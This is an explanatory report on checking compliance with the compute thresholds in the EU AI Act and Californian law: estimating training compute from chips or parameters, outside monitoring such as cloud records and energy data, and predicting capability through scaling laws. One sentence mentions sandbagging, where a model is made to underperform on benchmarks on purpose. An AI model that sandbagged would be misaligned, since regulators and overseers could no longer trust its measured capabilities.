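# Using the link between training compute and AI capability to check compliance with AI rules

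## What regulators try to learn from training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use training compute to decide which developers must test, secure and report on their models. They usually do this by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A regulator can use the link between compute and capability to predict roughly what a model can do from the compute used to train it, or to estimate roughly how much compute was used from what the model does.

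Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained a new language model with 9 × 10^24 operations. That is a tenth below the European threshold of 10^25, so the developer avoids a long list of duties. A Commission official has reason to doubt the number. She has reason to worry even if it is correct, because models do not suddenly become dangerous at 10^25 operations, and a model just below the threshold may be able to do everything that a model just above it can.

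### The quantity and the words around it

Most operations in AI training are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week at that rate comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so a model at the European threshold needs about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 4,000 chips for three months. Real training runs need more because their chips work below peak speed.

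A capability is something a model can do, such as writing a working program or finding a flaw in another program. Developers and outside testers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest run, the model learns to predict general data, for instance the next word of a text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program adjusts it towards whatever produced good answers.

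### The thresholds in law

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act sets the European threshold. A general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training used a cumulative total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations (consolidated text of 30 July 2026, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", and Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

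The Act regulates a model's capability, and the compute figure only creates a presumption of that capability. Under Article 52(2), a provider above the line may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it has the burden of showing this. Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) allow the Commission to designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks is also worded in terms of the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a), not the operation count. So the developer with 9 × 10^24 operations escapes the presumption, but if its own benchmark results put the model level with the most advanced ones, the literal text would still require it to notify the Commission.

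The European Commission uses a second, much lower figure to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, but a small company would find it hard to test its model against that definition. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give an indicative criterion, which a model meets if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this amount of compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on a large amount of data.

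A model's actual abilities can override this criterion. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and one trained with less is general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly competent. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. The developer in the example trained its language model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, ninety times the lower threshold, so it has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider whether or not the model crosses the upper threshold.

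Neither figure changed when the EU revised the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so the presumption in Article 51 stays as it was. The revision entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The upper figure may still change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. By May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10^25 line as "currently under review".

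State legislators in the US have set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 use the same threshold.

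The Californian rule sets a different threshold from the European one and also uses it differently. In California the compute count is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 meets that part of it, regardless of how well either performs. Californian legislators made the prediction about capability once, when they chose the number, whereas in the EU the Commission and the provider can reconsider that prediction for each model.

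### Why legislators chose compute

The Commission chose training compute because it wanted something simple to check and thought general-purpose models varied too much for a precise list of required capabilities to be feasible. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves open the option of using benchmarks later.

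Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute. One of their reasons is that a developer can calculate the compute of a planned run before it begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers have to do this anyway because runs of this size cost millions of dollars. Capability tests, by contrast, can't be run until the model exists. Under the AI Act, the two-week notification period can therefore start before training, when the provider learns that its model will meet the condition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, places that moment when the developer commits its chips to the final pre-training run, typically days to two weeks before the run starts.

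Another reason is that the cost of compute rises nearly in proportion to its quantity, so a threshold in FLOP separates developers by their means and spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, under what they call an optimistic assumption about 2024 rental prices. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which means a fixed threshold reaches smaller and smaller firms over time. To spare smaller firms, California's legislators also used a revenue test, limiting the heavier duties in SB 53 to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

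They also argue that outsiders can check the compute figure. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or model design. This reason matters most for compliance, but it is also the one where practice falls furthest short of principle. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator that only compares a provider's figures with one another will catch inconsistencies but miss fraud if the false figures are consistent. Independent records from cloud companies would help, but around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, the legal authority to demand the records is unclear, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

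The alternatives to compute have worse problems. A threshold in dollars would track the same thing less exactly, because nobody has settled whether salaries and failed experiments count toward the cost of a model. Benchmark scores are closer to what the law is meant to regulate, but they are available only after training, they change with the phrasing of the questions, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Compute is harder to game in that way, because a developer who cuts compute also cuts the capability that concerns the regulator. But this holds only for a given design and training method, which is a major limitation because methods improve every year and some developers have better ones than others.

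These advantages matter only if compute is related to risk, and Heim and Koessler are cautious about that link. Compute correlates with loss (a measure of a model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a cheap initial filter to choose which models need a more expensive evaluation, and should base the required safeguards on the results of that evaluation. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union, although the user count doesn't itself measure harm.

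That defence seems sound when a compute threshold only selects models for more scrutiny, but it is much weaker when a developer or regulator treats a figure below the threshold as proof that a model raises no concerns.

### Three questions about compliance

An official who enforces one of these laws must determine whether a model is covered, whether the compute figure its developer declared is true, and whether the developer or anyone else carried out a large training run without declaring it. Erben and colleagues call the last two problems under-reporting and non-declaring. The three questions are worth separating because some involve inferring capability from compute, and others involve inferring compute from capability.

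Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which models the rules cover. They take the amount of compute as given and predict capability from it. Under the European law, they presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. The risk of error lies in the prediction, because a wasteful developer may use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model, while an efficient one may train an excellent model with half the compute.

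An official who wants to check a developer's declared compute figure can start with the developer's paperwork. Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act require providers to document the computational resources used to train a model, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to hand over the documentation on request. The model's performance provides further evidence that does not depend on the developer's records. Erben and colleagues explain that formulas fitted to past models relate compute to loss, and loss to benchmark scores, so an examiner can work backwards from a model's scores to the compute that would ordinarily produce them. They recommend that a model which performs unusually well for its reported compute should "trigger further investigation". This recommendation is rightly modest, because a developer with better methods than its competitors would look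 the same as one that had understated its compute.

Performance evidence is especially useful for openly released models. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty, unless the model presents systemic risk. A developer who publishes a model's weights and says it was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP may therefore have no duty to keep the records that would confirm that figure. However, anyone can use the published weights to run benchmarks on the model.

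No version of this check could settle the case of the 9 × 10^24 model on its own, because the declared figure is within about 11% of the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of calculating a model's training compute, from its hardware and from its parameters, can disagree by a factor of two even when everyone is honest. They would treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only if it exceeded a factor of ten. Estimates from benchmark scores have a further source of error, because developers' methods differ. A regulator has a reasonable chance of exposing a developer who trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and declared a twentieth of it, but it would need the logs to catch one who trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and understated the figure by a fifth.

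Regulators mostly have to search for undeclared training runs. They can ask cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, keep a register of the biggest chip clusters, and protect employees who come forward. If the model is released to the public, its performance also helps. A strong model from a company that has notified nobody is a reason to ask how the company trained it, and Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate such a model without waiting for a notification. If the company keeps the model private, regulators have no scores from which to estimate its training compute.

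The official can address her other worry, that the model is dangerous whatever its compute, without estimating compute. Under the AI Act she can have the model evaluated, and if its capabilities match those of models above the compute threshold, the Commission can designate it. The model would then be covered even if the declared 9 × 10^24 operations were accurate. A false figure would be a separate breach, of the duty to document. Under SB 53, Californian officials cannot bring a model under the law because of its capabilities. If a developer there declares 9 × 10^25 operations and its model performs like one trained with several times as many, they have grounds to suspect the figure, but the law covers the model only if the true count is above the threshold.

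## Establishing how much compute a model used

An official who doubts a declared compute figure can recalculate it from the chips used for training, or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method from providers. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report the results of both, so that officials can compare them.

### Counting from the chips

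The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, and N is the number of chips. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes. L is the time the chips ran, in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached on average. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results.

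The European Commission gives the example of an image generator whose developer reported using 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. Multiplying that by a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model.

The 50% utilisation figure had to be assumed, and outsiders usually know less about utilisation than about any other input. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically reaches only 20% to 60% of peak speed, because chips wait for data to move through memory and because some calculations can't start until others finish. An auditor who knows everything except utilisation therefore gets a compute estimate that is uncertain by a factor of three.

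Peak speed can also mislead because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If a developer used several formats on the same chips and the records don't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate total compute.

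### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about hardware. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of data, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

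Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released language model with 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, on 1.56 × 10^13 tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the upper European threshold.

This formula omits the compute used by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others around it. That compute rises with the length of the text. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of it. When Erben and colleagues included attention and these passage lengths, they got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. They would switch to the longer calculation if a developer trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

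A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, P must be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, an auditor who puts the total into the formula will overstate the compute by a factor of 15. Outsiders can easily make this mistake because developers often publish the total prominently.

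### How closely the two counts agree

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. An outsider who knew only this could estimate the training compute by assuming values typical of large runs, which Erben and colleagues say last two to four months. With 16-bit numbers, 60 days at 20% utilisation gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and 120 days at 60% gives 1.0 × 10^26. The estimate based on the model's parameter count, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, lies inside this range, but the range spans a factor of six, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

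The comparison becomes useful when the auditor also has the training dates. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had logged only 30 days of training on those chips, utilisation would have to be almost 90%, and the auditor would have good reason to think some chips or weeks were missing from the record.

With full information, the two methods usually give similar results. Across 23 estimates for which developers had disclosed enough to use both, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Even in earlier work where researchers had to guess some inputs, the gap stayed within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would require a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, which is therefore very generous to developers. A developer who kept honest chip records but understated its token count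 fivefold would stay under that threshold. Even a threefold or fourfold gap is hard to explain as honest error, and a regulator who finds one should ask for the inputs behind both figures.

An auditor could easily miss that the hardware formula does not independently check the 6 × P × D estimate if it uses the developer's own utilisation figure. Developers commonly report "model FLOP utilisation", which they calculate by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. For a dense model, the operations per token are 6 × P, so utilisation is 6 × P × D ÷ (L × N × H). When the developer puts this into the hardware formula, the chips, peak speed and time cancel, leaving 6 × P × D, so the two estimates always match. For an independent check, the auditor needs chip-hours from someone other than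 the developer, such as the cloud company, and can then judge whether the utilisation they imply is believable.

Erben and colleagues would settle small differences between the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Under this rule, a developer could fall below the threshold even if one of its two counts was above it. For example, the developer who declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have reached that figure from a hardware count of 1.07 × 10^25 and a parameter count of 7.6 × 10^24.

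The European Commission asks providers for only one estimate of training compute, which should be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. It also expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For a declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a 30% margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider could meet the accuracy standard and still have crossed the 10^25 threshold without knowing it. The whole margin lies below the threshold only if the declared figure is about 7.7 × 10^24 or less.

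### What goes into the total

Both formulas depend on agreement about which operations to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule, with listed exceptions, that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's state at that moment.

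| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model generates during its own reinforcement learning | Counted, under the general rule | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including output thrown away | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not counted |
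| Training the "teacher" model used in distillation | Not counted | Not counted if the teacher is already finished |
| Exploratory experiments and abandoned training runs | Not counted | Not counted |
| Combining separately trained models | Compute of all of them added together | Shared training counted once and the rest added; in some designs only the largest model counted |

In reinforcement learning, generating the training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to produce each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so an auditor who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

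The proportions are less extreme in language models, but the simple formula still undercounts their compute. Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, because it needs only a forward pass. Suppose a model generates ten answers of similar length to each problem and is trained on only the best one. Each retained token then takes 20 × P operations for generation and 6 × P for training, or 26 × P in total. Applying 6 × P × D to only the retained tokens would understate this stage's compute by more than a factor of four.

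How much this affects the total depends on the size of the stage. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on selected examples added only about 1% to its pre-training compute. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted such a shift a year before they wrote, and rules that treat post-training compute as negligible may become outdated just as quickly.

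The two definitions conflict on synthetic data, meaning training material produced by AI models. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation behind all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation behind reusable data because such data resembles any other dataset and an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it, though they concede that recital 111 supports counting it. The Commission's rule also, oddly, lets a provider exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data if it publishes the data, but not if it keeps the same data private.

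In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Neither definition counts the compute used to train a finished teacher toward the student's total, although the Commission's rule on synthetic data does count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training material. A student's compute figure can therefore be accurate but small, even though much of its ability comes from a far larger training run.

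The Commission's rule and Erben and colleagues' approach differ most when models are combined. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single contribution, 10^25 FLOP, arguing that capability doesn't grow in proportion when models are joined. They acknowledge that a developer could use this to hide compute, but say they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

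The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, also leaves discarded branches out of the count, along with operations that a chip repeats only to save memory. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues are less strict and would not require developers to track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. A developer that tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP under this rule might have used nearly 1.125 × 10^25.

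The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both count every operation equally, regardless of how many bits each number uses. Erben and colleagues mostly agree, because models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform about equally well. They make an exception for an experimental design that stores parameters as single bits, suggesting that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. They calculated that figure from the energy each operation uses. The exception seems inconsistent with their own rule, because using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. It would also let a developer declare about a thirty-eighth of the usual total.

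When a company modifies another firm's model, regulators must also decide whose compute to count. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm could therefore retrain it with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the indicative threshold, although that much compute would trigger the presumption of systemic risk for a model trained from scratch.

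If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The firm retraining Llama would face a cutoff nearly four times lower if Meta's training compute were unknown. A modifier who exceeds the cutoff with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for that class. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the cutoff at present.

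### What outsiders can observe

So far the inputs have come from the developer. The best outside evidence comes from cloud companies' billing records, which show which chips were used, for how many hours, and how they were connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and rates the use of these records as possible today.

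Chip-hours can be converted fairly directly into a limit on training compute. At 60% utilisation, the top of the normal range, an H100 working with 16-bit numbers needs about 4.6 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold. A customer who used fewer than that very probably stayed below the threshold, although with 8-bit numbers the figure halves to 2.3 million. At 20% utilisation, the same 16-bit run takes about 14 million chip-hours, so a customer who used more than that had enough capacity to exceed the threshold even with inefficient training, but whether they did depends on what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold.

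A cloud company can check what its chips were doing with a classifier, a program trained to recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. When AI training is rare, though, most of the jobs such a classifier flags can be false alarms. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are AI training and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong, it will flag nine or ten of them along with about 50 other jobs. The 95% figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several cloud companies. Billing records have the same weakness, and they don't cover companies that own their chips.

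Auditors can also use energy records to estimate those companies' compute, because electricity suppliers meter large sites regardless of who owns the chips. An auditor can divide the energy consumed by the power each chip draws, with an allowance for cooling, to get chip-hours, and then apply the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues suggest using this as a third estimate alongside the provider's own two. It has the same uncertainty about utilisation as the hardware formula, plus possible errors in the type of chip and the share of power used for cooling.

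Energy data is even weaker evidence for discovering undeclared training runs. Training BLOOM, an openly released language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can also produce long, heavy loads. Ansari reports that no published study gives the rate at which detection based on power use mistakes other work for AI training. Until someone measures that rate, a suspicious power record can justify questioning the operator but not concluding that it broke the rules.

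Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data centre, and infrared images can show that it is giving off heat. An analyst can use the size of a site and its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it could use, and so how many chips it might hold, but not what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images as a less robust supplement to other evidence. The images would be least useful for small sites, which can matter a great deal because 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^25 operations in about 58 days.

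Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record them at the factory, count them again in the data centres, and use cameras to check that they stay there. For ordinary regulation, Erben and colleagues suggest that chip vendors could disclose large sales. Sales records show how much computing a company could do with the chips it bought, but they omit chips it rented or obtained by smuggling, so the company's real maximum can be higher.

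### From a ceiling to an estimate

All these observations measure capacity, and a developer never uses all its capacity on one model. The same chips run failed experiments, train other models and answer users' requests. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384, fewer than 5% of that number, although some of the 350,000 may not have been running at the time. At 40% utilisation, all 350,000 could perform about 4.4 × 10^27 operations in a year, more than a hundred times what the Llama run used.

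A register of only the largest clusters would leave out some sites that can train models above regulatory thresholds. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Meta used far fewer chips, 16,384, for a training run almost four times the European compute threshold. Capacity at one site also doesn't firmly limit a model's compute, because developers can divide a training run between data centres.

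To turn the ceiling into an estimate, someone has to account for the rest of the capacity, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The register must be more complete when the cluster is larger or the period is longer. Over 90 days, 16,384 H100s provide about 35 million chip-hours. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation needs 4.6 million of them, so inspectors could rule it out after verifying about 87% of the total. Over a year, 100,000 H100s provide 876 million chip-hours, and the same hidden run would take up about half of one percent. Inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of the chip-hours to rule it out, which requires far more precision than any of the estimates above provides.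 Compute accounting is therefore best suited to runs that take up a large part of a cluster.

Checking the entries is itself difficult. Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors re-run parts of a declared workload and see whether they get the same results. Companies and governments won't hand their models and data to a rival, so Scher and Thiergart say the re-running would have to happen in a data centre that all sides trust, which they say would be hard to arrange. Baker and colleagues would combine re-running with power meters or similar sensors attached to the chips, so that inspectors could check that the declared work is real and that it adds up to the expected total. This requires predicting how much power a workload should draw, which they list as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to pass the re-running test.

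Sensors combined with re-running are one of six largely independent layers of verification in their scheme. Two other layers are also technical: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between them. The remaining three, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. These need little new technology and could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An employee could, however, reveal that a training run lasted an extra month, which satellite images and electricity bills could not establish.

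The most direct solution would be for chips to count their own operations. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, memory use and power, according to Ansari, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's control software. Ansari considers them usable for domestic regulation where companies cooperate. There is no working prototype yet of a meter that could resist tampering by a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

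## Predicting a model's capability from its training compute

An official who knows a model's training compute can predict its capability using formulas that researchers have fitted to earlier models. She would predict the model's loss from its compute, then its benchmark scores from its loss, and then combine the scores into a capability index, a single number that summarises results on many benchmarks. Some researchers predict the scores directly from compute. Both methods work well for telling a small model from an enormous one, but poorly for telling apart two models near the same legal threshold.

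### From compute to loss

A tester measures a language model's loss by giving the model a text and recording, at each token, the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so higher probabilities mean a lower loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, model size and data grow. Several of the studies below start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

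loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the formula for compute, C ≈ 6 × P × D. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, because no model can predict text perfectly. A / P^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the error from limited data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses.

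If α and β are both 0.3, a developer who uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data halves both error terms but needs a hundred times the compute. Halving them again takes another hundredfold increase. Because returns diminish, researchers plot compute on a logarithmic scale and measure errors in powers of ten.

The formula also implies that total compute alone doesn't determine loss, because a developer can divide the same total between P and D in different ways. Many developers train a smaller model on more data than would minimize loss for their compute, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. If both exponents are 0.3, making the model ten times smaller and the dataset ten times larger than the best balance roughly doubles the first error term and halves the second. A balanced run could reach the same loss with less than a quarter of the compute. *Forecasting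 Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by converting each model's compute to the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla law. To do the same, an official needs the parameter and token counts as well as the total compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an extended version of the formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, whose training compute spanned more than eight powers of ten. The extension added terms for the year of publication to allow for improving methods. The models' losses on three standard bodies of text came mostly from published papers. After comparing about 90 variants of the formula, they chose one with an R² of around 0.91 on models left out of the fitting, meaning it accounted for about 91% of the variation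 in those models' losses. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms.

That R² is higher than an official could expect from a compute figure alone, because the formula also used the publication year, separate parameter and token counts, and different constants for each body of text. The losses were also noisy because researchers had split text into tokens in different ways. Larger models and better methods arrived together, which made it hard to separate their effects.

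The data end in 2023, but later researchers have mostly accepted that loss is predictable and disagreed about what that implies. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, call scaling laws for loss well established but find little consensus on how to extend them to the tasks people care about. Predictions of loss are most accurate when a developer extrapolates from its own smaller runs. An outside official has to use constants from other developers' models, so differences between those developers' methods add to the error in the official's prediction.

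### From loss to a benchmark score

A benchmark score can't rise without limit. A model with too little compute scores no better than guessing, a model with a great deal gets nearly everything right, and in between the score climbs. Researchers usually describe this with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

The logarithm is base ten, and a and b are constants fitted to past models. Replacing the score with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, turns the formula into a straight line. Its slope, b, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.

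Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a curve to 809 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for guessing. After allowing for the developer and the release period, they found a slope of 0.79. At that slope, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%, so the benchmark is informative only in the middle of its range. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so the data are compatible with ten times the compute multiplying the odds of a right answer by about 1.5 to 3.2.

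Predicting benchmark scores from loss adds much more error than predicting loss from compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced one cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Using five families of openly released models, they measured how closely results on each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks followed training compute. Their first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which is close to what a scaling law predicts. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.

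When they then compared the correct answer only with the other answer choices, as a multiple-choice test does, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they recorded only whether the model's top choice was right. The measures ranked in a similar order on most of the other benchmarks.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to the most likely wrong one, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives 0.04 to the right answer but 0.05 to the wrong one, so it answers incorrectly. A scaling law for loss predicts the rise from 0.02 to 0.04 but not the change in the wrong answer's probability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could fit scaling laws to the incorrect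 answers as well. The models they studied were small by today's standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, but developers and testers still use multiple-choice benchmarks widely, and the mechanism doesn't depend on model size.

Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but whole tasks can behave irregularly too. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from earlier experiments by Gadre and colleagues and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

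The 39% figure is harsh on scaling laws, because Lourie and colleagues counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, even though an S-curve can fit it well after the fact. But they are right that such improvement is hard to forecast. If every existing model is still on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, nobody can tell from their scores how much more compute it will take for scores to start rising.

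They also found that small changes to an experiment could change the trend. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One group's results rose and fell as loss improved, while the other's followed a clean scaling law. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Two training datasets appeared equally good for one task when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but one appeared much better when they measured it on computer code. They drew on only two sets of experiments and expect that better methods may solve some of these problems.

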